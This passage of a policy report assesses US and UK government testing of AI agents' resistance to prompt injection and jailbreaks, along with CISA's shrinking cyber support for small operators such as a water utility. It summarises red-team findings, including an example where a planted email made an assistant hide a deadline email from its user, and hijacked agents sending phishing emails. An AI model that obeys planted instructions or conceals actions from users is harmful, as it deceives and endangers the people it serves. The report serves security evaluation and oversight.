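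UK AISI tested a different part of the same product. From May 2025, it attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. The work began before either product was public and continued through both releases. UK AISI looked for "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer a wide range of questions it should refuse.

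OpenAI gave UK AISI far more access than an attacker would have, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Several of the vulnerabilities were configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. In response to the reports, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, corrected how it enforced some policies and retrained some of its filters.

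By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led OpenAI to ban a real attacker. The stronger safeguards protect the public from dangerous users but help the utility less, because its main worry is an outsider who plants instructions in a document.

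The two institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers got past the filters with prompt injection, requests disguised in ciphers, universal jailbreaks and automated searches for better attacks. Anthropic then changed the design of the system and improved particular filters. The summary includes no success rates, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

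### Public competitions

Competitions let government testers try more attack methods than their own team could devise, because they bring in hundreds of outside attackers who compete for prizes. In an early competition, UK AISI and its partners had participants attack 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. The participants submitted 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks, and more than 60,000 of these made an agent break its rules, for example by giving access to private data. Attackers got nearly every agent to carry out most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

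The centre joined UK AISI and several developers in a later competition, hosted by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results for 13 models from nine developers in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

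The participants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled a marketing message in the same inbox and used it to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the utility example, the agent likewise hid the false maintenance order from the employee.

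In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an automated judge scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 for concealment and similar criteria. An attack counted as successful only if it passed both checks. The organisers set the judge's pass mark at 7 based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

The overall success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2 per cent. But they could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded. Success rates from two competitions are comparable only if both use the same measure.

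The attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to trigger, whereas a dishonest contractor would have to guess what the utility's employee might ask. But they had only one turn and could not adapt to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, so those models might behave differently in a product that uses it.

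NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that more capable models were not consistently more secure, so the utility can't assume when choosing a product that the most powerful model will resist manipulation best. Attacks that defeated the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but attacks developed against less robust models were less likely to work on the more robust ones. Some general strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families. Switching vendors might therefore reduce the utility's exposure but would be unlikely to remove it.

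Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the two government institutes received the full data. The developers have not published a list of the repairs that followed. Several developers sponsored the competition, and their employees co-wrote the paper with staff from both institutes. This gave the organisers technical help and access to the models, but it also means the competition was not a fully external check. The organisers did hide the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour or target a particular company.

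According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in 2026, most recently in August, with the centre and UK AISI as partners. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest on "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. This contest is closer to what operators use, though it still won't include their own settings. Repeated rounds may show whether models are improving, but new scenarios each time will make the rates harder to compare.

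### Tests of Chinese models

The centre has published more about Chinese models than about any single American product. It can test open-weight models without an agreement, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Every model below was public when the centre tested it, and all the tests were model-level.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent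 for the American models.

"Twelve times as likely" is hard to use without the underlying rates, because it could mean a rise from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent. The centre ran downloaded copies of the models and did not use DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results are therefore most relevant to an organisation that hosts a DeepSeek model itself, because DeepSeek's service might have extra filters that change the outcome.

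By July 2026 the results were more mixed. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the centre's tests of an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a few weeks earlier. The testers hid hijacking attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make the model carry out one of four malicious tasks. They tried 31 publicly known attacks on separate practice cases and chose the best one for each combination of task and hiding place, but none of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

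The centre then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, repeating the process five times. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. But it is closer to what a determined attacker would do, and the earlier results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much the success rate can rise when testers write attacks for a particular model.

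The centre tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, and the Chinese models without any filters, as someone who downloaded them would run them. That comparison is useful to a utility choosing between a hosted American product and a Chinese model on its own servers, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the filters.

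GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were inconsistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used a jailbreak, but it refused none of 10 longer tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. NIST adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove all its refusals.

Other assessments give a prospective operator less information about security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers the model's abilities, political censorship and popularity, but does not include a hijacking test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers ability and cost, though it does show why independent testing is useful. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, whereas the centre's tests, which included some unpublished problems, put it about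 eight months behind.

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to see how well it could carry out cyberattacks. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, which the testers ran with some of their safeguards switched off. The simulated network had no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

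For the utility, the assessment is mainly a warning about what intruders might soon be able to do. Someone could use Kimi K3 to attack a poorly defended network that uses no AI. The assessment does not establish whether an assistant running on Kimi K3 would obey a hidden instruction in a contractor's report.

Testing a model's ability to attack also carries risks. OpenAI disclosed that a server set up during UK AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026 had hosted attack code on the public internet. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour.

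### How a finding reaches an operator

An operator that never asked for a test can still benefit from one if the developer hosts the model. ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so when OpenAI repaired it, customers didn't have to install anything, and many probably never knew about the flaw.

The water utility gets its assistant through a vendor. If the vendor uses a developer's hosted model, an improvement to that model may reach the assistant automatically, or the vendor may have to move to a newer version first. Vendors sometimes keep an old version so that their product behaves predictably. The utility can ask which model version the assistant uses, how long the vendor takes to adopt security updates, and whether the vendor reads the government's test results.

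Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that organisations have already downloaded. These organisations learn of findings mainly through public warnings, and they must respond themselves by installing a newer model, adding filters or limiting what the system can do.

| System tested | Status when tested | Repair on record | What an operator would need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Public | None reported | Limit what an agent can do, and ask about newer models |
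| ChatGPT Agent, security | Public, after early access | Fixed within one business day | Nothing, because OpenAI runs the service |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological safeguards | Before and during release | Changes to product, policy enforcement and filters | Nothing, because OpenAI runs the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, filters | Several versions of the filters | Changes to design and filters | Nothing if Anthropic runs the filters |
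| Thirteen models in the competition | Public by the time the results appeared | Attacks shared with developers, no repairs listed | Compare models before buying |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Public and downloadable | None reported | Choose another model or add outside controls |
| GLM-5.2 | Public and downloadable | None reported | Add outside controls, and test against new attacks |
| Kimi K3 | Public, with a download due within days | None reported | Strengthen ordinary network defences |

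A developer may have fixed a flaw without reporting it. Developers continually retrain their models and may improve them without linking the change to a particular test. But operators can't rely on a fix until someone describes it.

Some findings never reach operators. A developer may receive a private report, decide that the weakness is too costly to fix and tell nobody. The government may also withhold its results, for instance because publishing them would help attackers. Either way, the utility would keep using the assistant as before. It would also miss a public warning if nobody on its staff knew which model the product contained.

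All of these findings concern models or products. No government agency appears to have published comparable results for a single operator, such as the share of planted documents that led to a false order at one utility. CISA's lessons from its red-team assessments in August 2026 came from ordinary networks.

CISA's confidentiality terms could explain some of this gap. CISA may have tested AI assistants and kept the results private, or included them in general statistics without mentioning AI. Few operators may have asked for such tests, or the testers may have concentrated on conventional systems. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct. CISA could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many assessments included a language model and what the testers most often found, without naming anyone.

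### The agreements with developers

The centre has no power to demand access to a closed model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the centre's duties since June 2025 also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. There may be some tension between this duty and its testing work, especially if it finds a serious fault in an American product sold abroad.

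In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release and assessment after it. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Assessment after release, such as the ChatGPT Agent test, is useful because attackers keep developing new methods and developers keep adding tools and connections to products already on sale.

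The agreements are between the government and the developers, so they give the water utility no right to a test, a report or a fix. If the centre found that a Microsoft model was easy to hijack, the utility would depend on Microsoft to fix the weakness, or on Microsoft or the centre to disclose it.

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials told the centre to remove its announcement of the May agreements while the administration completed its executive order on advanced AI. Removing the announcement makes the terms harder for outsiders to check, but does not cancel the agreements.

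In August 2026, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CNA says it covers testing before deployment and gives the centre a part. The White House does not appear to have published the text, so operators cannot tell which models the framework covers, whether developers must fix what the testers find, or whether anyone will see the results. A framework that stops at release would also miss weaknesses that arise at installation.

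### How independent are the US testers?

The testers' independence matters because an operator usually can't repeat a government test and has to trust the people who ran it. Developers can limit what testers are able to examine, and officials can decide which findings to publish. Both have happened to some degree, though there is no public evidence that anyone altered a result.

When access is voluntary, a company can refuse a test or restrict it to certain versions, and testers who want further access may be reluctant to embarrass the company. But cooperation also gave UK AISI a view of OpenAI's safeguards that no outsider could have had, and it led to repairs. Voluntary testing seems better at getting faults fixed than at informing customers about them.

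It also skews the public record. The centre can publish a critical report on an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's permission, while the most detailed account of its work on ChatGPT Agent came from OpenAI. Counting the critical reports would therefore exaggerate how much worse the Chinese models are. The direct comparisons in those reports are better evidence, because the centre ran the same tests on all the models compared.

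Politics has affected how the results are presented. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support a warning about the DeepSeek models, but they don't show that every foreign model is dangerous. To the centre's credit, it later reported that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, resisted hijacking well, although a harsher verdict would have better suited the administration's message.

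In June 2026, Hindustan Times reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The centre continued to evaluate models internally. The halt cannot have been complete, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments are dated July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

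AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reports that the centre was no longer publishing its research. Two weeks later, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI increases what people can do, so it was still publishing on methods. But the utility can't learn from a draft on methods whether its assistant's model has a known weakness.

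In April 2026 the centre got a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, but the White House forced him out within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. AP puts the centre's annual funding at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reports that staff have left.

White House involvement in the centre began before the October reports about moving three senior officials to the White House. CNA, citing The Information, reports that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. The three officials would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official justified the move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously,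 told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because a well-funded centre could run more tests but publish fewer of the results. OpenAI has asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, but this could reflect either respect for its testers or a preference for a civilian partner over the security agencies.

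Given these doubts, an operator can judge how far to trust a result by how much detail accompanies it. The GLM-5.2 report gives the number of attacks, the settings and the filters, so another laboratory could run a similar test and challenge the findings. A statement without such detail that a model is secure would deserve less trust, whichever agency made it. If the centre has published nothing about the model in the utility's assistant, that is not evidence that the model is safe, because the centre may not have tested it or may have found faults it was not free to disclose.

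## Does the help reach the organisations that need it, and does it lower their risk?

CISA's free help appears to reach only a small share of the organisations that could ask for it, and the agency has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. It is harder to establish whether the help lowers anyone's risk, because officials have mostly counted the services they provide. Their figures also don't separate AI systems from the rest of an organisation's network, so the water utility can use them to judge what to expect from CISA in general, but not how well CISA would test its assistant.

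### How many organisations use CISA's services

More than 11,000 partners were using Cyber Hygiene, CISA's free scanning service, in August 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report on a panel of CISA officials at the Black Hat security conference. Many more organisations could sign up. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) gives an estimate of 300,000 organisations that would have to report incidents under the 2024 draft rule, and 11,000 is less than 4 per cent of that number. The comparison is rough, since some scanning partners may fall outside the rule and critics want the final version to cover fewer organisations.

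The gap is also large within the water sector. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of Suzu Labs, put the number of small water utilities at 50,000 in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency*. Even if all 11,000 scanning partners were small water utilities, nearly four in five small water utilities would not receive the scanning.

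Scanning is automated, so CISA can extend it fairly cheaply. At the 2025 panel Robert Costello, then the agency's chief information officer, promised easier sign-up and a portal where partners could follow their scans. Costello has since left the agency, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026).

Help from people is much scarcer. CISA's biography of one official, *James H. Harrell II*, mentions ten regional offices and more than 600 field personnel. That is about one person for every 80 small water utilities, and these staff also serve hospitals, power companies and cities, and advise on physical security.

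Penetration testing takes even longer. CISA's Risk and Vulnerability Assessment lasts ten working days, so a team working 250 days a year could complete at most 25. Testing each small water utility once a decade would require 200 such teams working on no other sector, which no plausible budget would cover. CISA therefore has to choose which organisations to test, and most utilities will need another way to check their systems.

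The wait for a test carried out by people depends on the length of the queue. An estimate from before the staff cuts may be out of date, so the county should ask for a current one.

Nick Andersen, now CISA's acting director, told CyberScoop in September 2025 that he could not think of a case in which someone had contacted the agency and not been connected to the right resources. This may be true, but "resources" can mean either a guidance document or a team of testers, and the claim does not cover organisations that never contacted CISA.

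### Why small operators depend on free help

James A. Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that he had met with the water utilities' association of one of the largest US states two years earlier. Many of its members were local facilities with about 12 employees, one of whom looked after cybersecurity in his spare time. At a utility like this, that employee would also have to read the AI vendor's contract, check the assistant's permissions and notice a false maintenance order, while a large electricity company can hire a firm to do that work.

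Small operators can still attract capable attackers. In Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025), a former official named Grotto called it "a fool's errand" to expect a rural water utility to take on China's Ministry of State Security. He also doubted that states or automation could fully replace federal support, because states would need more money and AI tools were years from doing all the work. Grotto was speaking in July 2025. An executive order of June 2026 has since instructed CISA to make such tools easier for local utilities to get, but somebody at the utility would still have to install them and act on their warnings.

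A weakness at a small organisation can also harm larger ones. Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* (2025) gives the example of banks and electric grid operators, which may have excellent defences but smaller suppliers that remain open to attack. Industry executives told Axios that small businesses and local utilities were losing trust in the government as CISA pulled back. The county's IT department may not bother to apply if it has heard that the agency is shrinking.

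The smallest utilities may also be the least likely to ask for help, even though they need it most. Someone at the utility has to know the service exists, get the agreement signed, arrange the test with the vendor and then fix the weaknesses it finds. A list of 40 weaknesses is of limited use to a utility whose only security employee has a few hours a week to work through it.

### The loss of staff and the 2027 budget

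CISA lost nearly 1,000 employees in the first half of 2025, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Cybersecurity Dive, citing an internal email, reported that by the end of May five of the agency's six operational divisions and six of its ten regional offices had lost or were about to lose their top officials. A county would usually go to its regional office for advice.

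Nextgov/FCW's *Former and current officials clash over CISA's role in US cyber defenses* (2025) quotes Rob Joyce, a former National Security Agency official, as saying that the government had "backslid". He argued that it had lost working relationships and technical expertise along with its leaders. CISA's officials disagreed. Chris Butera, then acting head of its cybersecurity division, accepted that the agency had lost people but said that it still had a very talented workforce, citing its round-the-clock response to serious flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. That response is evidence that CISA can still handle an emergency, but it does not show that the agency has enough testers to visit utilities that have not been attacked.

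By February 2026 the criticism came from both parties. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported that two information-sharing centres for state and local governments had lost federal funding, and that organisations that used to turn to CISA for help were looking instead to industry alliances, consultants and other governments. The article relies heavily on anonymous sources, but Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, said on the record that many of the "best and brightest" had left CISA.

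The administration has asked for further cuts in fiscal year 2027, but published accounts differ on their size. McKay, citing the Congressional Research Service, put the request at about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than CISA received in 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported a cut of up to $707 million and 766 full-time posts, while ITPro reported about $700 million and 900 jobs. The outlets may be comparing the request with different years. Congress may not agree to the cut, since it reduced an earlier proposed cut of $495 million to about $300 million.

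One proposal would directly affect organisations outside the federal government. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026) reports that the request would leave the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which manages CISA's relations with its partners, with 62 positions. CISA said the division would concentrate on supporting the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, replied that CISA needs the division to set up information-sharing agreements. The county could lose its contacts in Washington even if the testing teams stayed the same size.

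### Which services ended in August 2026

CISA's regional staff stopped offering six free assessments in late August 2026, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators*. The six were a cyber resilience review, a cyber resilience survey, a cyber infrastructure survey, and assessments of ransomware readiness, incident management and dependence on outside suppliers.

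In these assessments, regional advisers worked with an organisation to identify its weaknesses and recommend improvements. An adviser might have asked the county who could switch off the assistant, or how staff would write work orders without it. The assessment of external dependencies could also have covered the AI vendor and the company that hosts its model. None of the six assessments was a vulnerability scan or a penetration test.

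| Service | Did it end in August 2026? | Recent evidence about it |
|---|---|---|
| Six assessments by regional advisers | Yes | CISA refers organisations to its performance goals instead |
| Cyber Hygiene scanning | Not on the list | CISA offered it to states and localities in September 2025 |
| Vulnerability assessments and penetration tests | Not on the list | CISA offered vulnerability assessments in September 2025 |
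| Red-team assessments | Not on the list | CISA published lessons from two in August 2026 |

The 2025 entries come from *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments*, so scanning and penetration testing seem to have continued after the August decision. But CISA could still offer both with fewer people to carry out the tests, so the county should ask whether a team is available.

CISA said it was ending the assessments to reduce redundancy. Butera added that the agency routinely reviews its services and retires some, according to CADE's *CISA retires six cybersecurity assessment programmes for critical infrastructure*. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that workload was another reason. The redundancy argument has some force, since several of the six assessments overlapped. A utility could have answered many similar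 questions in a resilience review, a resilience survey and an infrastructure survey.

The disagreement is mainly about the replacement. CISA now directs organisations to its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which come with a questionnaire. Calderone said the goals help an organisation decide what to fix first but don't show how secure it is. He recommended pairing them with CISA's Cyber Security Evaluation Tool, a free program whose older versions still contain all six retired assessments. The county could download the program and answer the same questions as before, but it would no longer have an adviser to help interpret the results.

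John Strand, who owns the security testing company Black Hills Information Security, made a broader criticism in the same set of comments. He said that many organisations that relied on the six programmes had neither the money nor the staff to replace them, and that CISA was withdrawing them while attacks on infrastructure were increasing. His objection runs against his commercial interest, because the loss of free alternatives would bring his company customers.

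Calderone was more cautious about what the country had lost. He knew of no public data on how many operators had used the assessments or what difference they had made, and he doubted that CISA's regional staff would ever have reached all the small water utilities. Ending the six programmes may have changed little if few utilities used them, but if many did, CISA has withdrawn a service that small operators valued. Figures on past use by size of organisation would do much to settle the argument.

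### Hiring and the "CISA 2030" strategy

CISA has also started hiring again. The Record reported that Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, promised in late June 2026 to refill about 600 jobs and described the agency as "about half-staffed". Andersen named regional field workers among the priorities. According to Calderone, CISA had begun making 329 job offers, but by late August it was unclear how many people had started work.

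Emerson Brooking, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, told McKay that the new hiring was "not durable" because the budget request would cut most or all of the field operations that help infrastructure operators. Congress could resolve the conflict between the hiring and the request by funding the posts. Until it does, a regional office may hesitate to promise the county a test a year in advance.

In October 2026 CISA published a five-year plan, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered it on 26 October. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*, CISA will begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, submit a plan with measures of success within 180 days, and report on its progress within a year. If those periods run from late October, the review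 should start by the end of December 2026 and the measures should be ready by late April 2027.

The strategy includes securing new technologies such as "superintelligence", which is probably the administration's new name for AI. CISA also intends to equip the advisers in its ten regional offices. Help Net Security's summary doesn't mention testing the AI systems that operators have installed. Spring and Bawa wrote in 2024 that CISA offered such tests. CISA could use the service review to decide whether it still does, and state this clearly in its catalogue. It could also use the review to end more services.

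### Other help in the United States

The Energy Department's AI-FORTS programme (Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems) deals more directly with AI. The department launched it in 2024 to study threats that use AI, defences that use AI, and the protection of AI that energy companies have already deployed. ExecutiveGov reports that the programme's head, Sage Briscoe, wants organisations to assess whether new software could give attackers another way into their networks.

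Much of the programme is about using AI for defence. One project, C2E2, detects and locates cyber threats on energy systems, with 95 per cent accuracy according to the department. Such a tool might help an electric utility, but its accuracy doesn't show whether an attacker could manipulate the utility's own AI assistant.

STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems) is closer to post-deployment testing. Sandia National Laboratories leads the project with AI-FORTS money. Researchers place AI systems in emulated environments, which combine computer networks with simulated physical equipment, and observe how the systems perform in realistic conditions and under attack. Testers use the Energy Department's Mjölnir testbed to attack a model directly, whereas STAISYS can also show how an AI system's bad decision would affect the equipment. For example, if an AI system recommends how to route power after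 a line fails, testers could feed it false sensor readings in an emulated grid and see whether its advice would overload another line, without risking a real blackout.

STAISYS is a research project for the energy sector, not a service any utility can order. The water utility might learn from published methods, but it would need to find testers elsewhere.

Several states have increased their direct help to local operators, according to Calderone. But some state help consists largely of referrals to CISA. In April 2026, Secure Montana's *Resources & Tools* page pointed organisations to CISA's scans and to five of its assessments and surveys, four of which ended in August. A state that wants to fill the gap would have to pay for its own advisers. Federal money may help, since the Department of Homeland Security has a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity and another for tribes.

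Project Watershed 250 has launched in Texas, offering water utilities free vulnerability assessments and red-teaming, and Calderone said it should expand nationwide. He didn't say whether its testers examine AI systems, so the county would have to ask.

### The red-team advisory of August 2026

CISA's most detailed recent evidence about its own tests is its advisory on two red-team assessments, which it ran at the same time with nearly identical methods. One was of an organisation that provided government services and facilities, and the other was of a water and wastewater utility. The utility did much better, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The utility's staff isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and later blocked an attempt to reach the network that controls its equipment.

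At the government services organisation, nobody noticed the attack until CISA told them. Its security staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, many of which their software ranked as more serious than the real ones. They looked at some alerts the red team had caused, but could not work out who owned the system and dismissed them. The red team then read the security staff's email to check that nobody suspected anything. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the organisation had several security teams that could not see one another's alerts, and no written procedure for escalating problems.

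Fast detection didn't protect the water utility either. After its staff cut off the first intrusion, CISA's team started again from a foothold inside the network. The team eventually took full control of both organisations' networks. At the utility, it found a password stored in plain text and later gained access to every employee's email through the cloud. A real intruder might not have got a second chance, but one who stole an employee's login could have started from a similar position.

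One of the shared weaknesses is relevant to AI. Neither organisation had switched on a cloud control that restricts accounts belonging to applications rather than people, and an AI assistant uses an application account. If the county had the same gap, an intruder might take over the assistant's account and open false maintenance orders without having to trick the model. Neither WaterISAC nor Paganini mentions an AI system at the two organisations, so the link to AI is an inference from how such assistants connect to a network.

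### What two volunteers can show

The two cases show that these weaknesses occur at real organisations, and they describe in detail how an attack can go unnoticed. Other operators can use those details without knowing how common the weaknesses are. For example, the county could check for passwords stored in plain text and ask who is authorised to disconnect a computer at night.

These two cases are weak evidence of how common such failures are. Suppose that CISA had picked the two organisations at random, and that its team could fully compromise a share *p* of all operators. The probability of compromising both would be *p*². Even if *p* were only 25 per cent, the team would compromise both organisations in about one in 16 such pairs. The usual standard rules out values of *p* that would produce this result less than 5 per cent of the time, so two successes are compatible with any *p* above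 about 22 per cent.

The real uncertainty is greater, because CISA did not choose the two organisations at random. Bennet reported that both had asked for the assessment. Organisations that volunteer may take security more seriously than others, or they may have a reason to worry. CISA also decides which cases to write up, and may prefer those with clear lessons. Its earlier advisories have the same limits. CISA (2023) described a red team that kept its access to an organisation's network and moved between several sites. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) covered another organisation that had requested its test.

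Testers used almost the same methods on the two organisations in the 2026 advisory, but the outcomes differed. CISA attributes the difference to well-tuned alerts and staff with the authority to act, and WaterISAC says that the utility did not owe its success to a bigger budget. These explanations are plausible because the testers watched the defenders at work. But the organisations belonged to different sectors and had different structures, so nobody can tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed.

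The advisory also describes both organisations before they had acted on CISA's reports. To find out whether the assessments made them safer, CISA would have to attack them again after the repairs.

### Evidence that organisations make repairs

The best figure on outcomes is for organisations that did not ask for help. Since the start of 2021, CISA has used subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems it finds on the internet. Butera said in August 2025 that CISA had warned more than 3,000 organisations in this way and, in 80 per cent of cases, persuaded them to shield the systems from the internet.

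These organisations did not volunteer, so unusual enthusiasm for security can't explain the result. Shielding a system also removes a specific danger, because outsiders can no longer reach it directly. However, the figure comes from CISA itself, and some owners would have found and fixed the problem anyway. The figure also covers only weaknesses visible from outside, which would include the trial interface that the vendor left open at the county utility but not the assistant's supervisor rights.

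The county can't assume that 80 per cent of operators would also repair the faults found in a full test. Taking a system off the internet may need one firewall change, but repairing the assistant took new permissions, a new approval screen, an agreement with the vendor and a second test.

Peterson (2025), who writes about the security of industrial control systems, criticised CISA for its "near total lack of metrics" on whether it had reduced risk for private operators. In his view, the government had measured activity, such as the number of reports written and groups set up. He concluded that CISA's defenders can't show what good its spending did, and that nobody will be able to show the harm if cuts end that spending.

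Peterson also thought much of the work had been of little value. He cited guidance that repeated basic advice and expensive programmes that found flaws experts already knew about. He saw an opportunity in the cuts, because infrastructure companies could hire the experts who left. That option is open to a company with a security team but not to a utility with 12 employees. Butera's figure, which came after Peterson's article, at least partly answers his complaint, although it covers internet-facing systems in general and not industrial equipment.

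In August 2026 five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study CISA's workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). They wrote that "little is known about the impact" on CISA's programmes and services, according to ITPro. They want to know how the workforce has changed over five years, which programmes the cuts affected and how CISA plans its hiring. Such a study could show Congress which services have shrunk. To establish whether those services had made anyone safer, GAO would also have to compare organisations that used them with similar ones that did not.

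### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Comparing the number of breaches at organisations that use CISA's services with the number elsewhere is an unreliable way to measure whether the services lower risk, because careful organisations may be more likely to sign up. For example, scanning might have no effect at all, while a careful utility has a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 6 per cent chance. If 80 per cent of the utilities that sign up are careful, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, then 2.8 per cent of the scanned utilities will have an incident each year and 5.2 per cent of the others, so scanning would seem to cut the risk nearly in half.

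The bias can also make the help look less effective than it is. Some organisations ask for help because they have just had a bad year, so they may look worse than average even if the help is excellent. Better detection also distorts the comparison. The government services organisation in the August advisory would have reported no incident, because it didn't notice one. If CISA's advice improves its monitoring, it may report more attacks next year despite being safer.

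CISA could avoid most of these problems by using its waiting list. Section 659 requires it to set priorities by risk, so it could group applicants with similar risk and draw lots within each group to decide who gets a penetration test this year and who gets one next year. Nobody would lose a test that CISA had the capacity to provide. A year later, it would test both halves and compare them. Because the order was random, careful and careless organisations should be spread about equally between the two.

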